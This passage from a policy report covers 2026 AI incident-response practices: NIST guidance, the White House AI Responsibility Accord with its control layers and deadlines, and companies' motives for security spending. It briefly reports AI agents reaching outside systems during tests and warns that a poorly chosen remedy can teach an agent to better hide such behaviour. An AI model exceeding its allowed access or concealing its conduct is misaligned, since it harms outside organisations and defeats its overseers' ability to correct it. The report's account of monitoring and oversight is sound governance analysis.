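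To recover, the developer rebuilds the environment from copies it has verified and checks that every control works. It can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the agent was still in training, the developer should also avoid remedies that teach it to repeat or better hide the behaviour.

The developer should report the incident to the supplier, even if the supplier's server was only used to reach another system, and meet any legal reporting duties. It should then voluntarily share details with NIST's testing centre and the NSA and, where appropriate, with the public "as early as feasible", The Vanguard USA reports. That wording does not specify a number of days, so it would not have settled the dispute between OpenAI and Australia.

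Much of this resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic had announced in August. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies also drew on a workshop in May, the testing centre's own experience and comments from an industry consortium, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. The two companies already had most of this work under way. The practices may matter more to smaller developers and testing firms, which can adopt them without having a serious incident first.

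In TechRadar, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are aimed at developers and neglect victims. By his estimate, about half of the roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October involved an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent when it was affected. The practices tell developers to notify victims, but a hospital, for example, also needs to know how to recognise an agent in its own systems. His company sells help with this problem, but the gap is real. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

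### The Accord and the task force

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page pledge to add four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

- internal controls that monitor models in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
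- an independent outside auditor who assesses the same things
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

If a company's monitors stop recording one group of tests, the internal team should notice and repair the fault. If it does not, the auditor should discover that records are missing and tell the board committee, which can ask management why nobody noticed. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure told MeriTalk that this structure works only if auditors can see the underlying records, including records of what models did after release.

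Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had already made the 2023 commitments, and SpaceX is the only signatory of the Accord that had not. The Accord has no penalties, and Trump expects the companies to police each other. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. They have until 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 12 November Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents (CNA).

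The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance |

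An auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to audit against until late January, and a board committee that meets by the deadline may have little to review. There is no reported date for publishing an auditor's findings.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and let the public check the results. The Accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments because it sets dates and names who should check the work, although the companies will write the standards themselves. It also has a narrower group of signatories. For public checking, it provides for an auditor who reports to the company's own board.

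If the companies keep their promise to meet regularly and set standards, plaintiffs could use the meetings against them in court. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow down, or "pace", AI development.

### Why companies act without orders, and where the motives run out

AI companies have done some of their most expensive voluntary security work because they feared theft. In early April 2026, two months before Trump signed the 2026 order, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences because it thought Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer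 data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

By Anthropic's own account, this effort failed to cover testing, especially tests that outside partners ran. One would expect this if companies prioritise the risks they face themselves. Someone who steals the weights harms Anthropic directly, while a model that strays from a test harms another organisation first. Fear of theft may also partly explain the low score for weight security in the 2025 study, because it gives a company a reason both to protect its weights and to keep quiet about how it does so.

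Customers can reward good security only if they can see it. Just 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's count gave the exact model and version involved, so a business often could not have checked whether it was using the same one. Reputation among other developers seems to have worked faster. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Meta disclosed its own incident six days after Anthropic's announcement. AI executives publicly pressed OpenAI for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. Anthropic urged other developers in July to search their records, but Google's incidents stayed private until September.

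Fear of being sued may lead a developer to improve its controls while publishing less about its failures. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the ten federal practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, which gives companies a reason to follow them. They also recommend that lawyers direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that the findings can stay confidential.

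The effect of expecting rules is harder to separate from the effect of rules that already exist. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for laws that had already passed, so it is better evidence for the effect of legislation than of expecting it. In the 2023 commitments, companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same subjects took effect. The Accord says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time".

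Competition limits all of these motives. A company that spends an extra 20% on monitoring, or holds back a model for weeks, loses ground to competitors that don't. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival went without them. Anthropic wrote in August that pacing across the industry, unlike a pause within one company, needs coordination between companies and government. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of doing this "as soon as possible".
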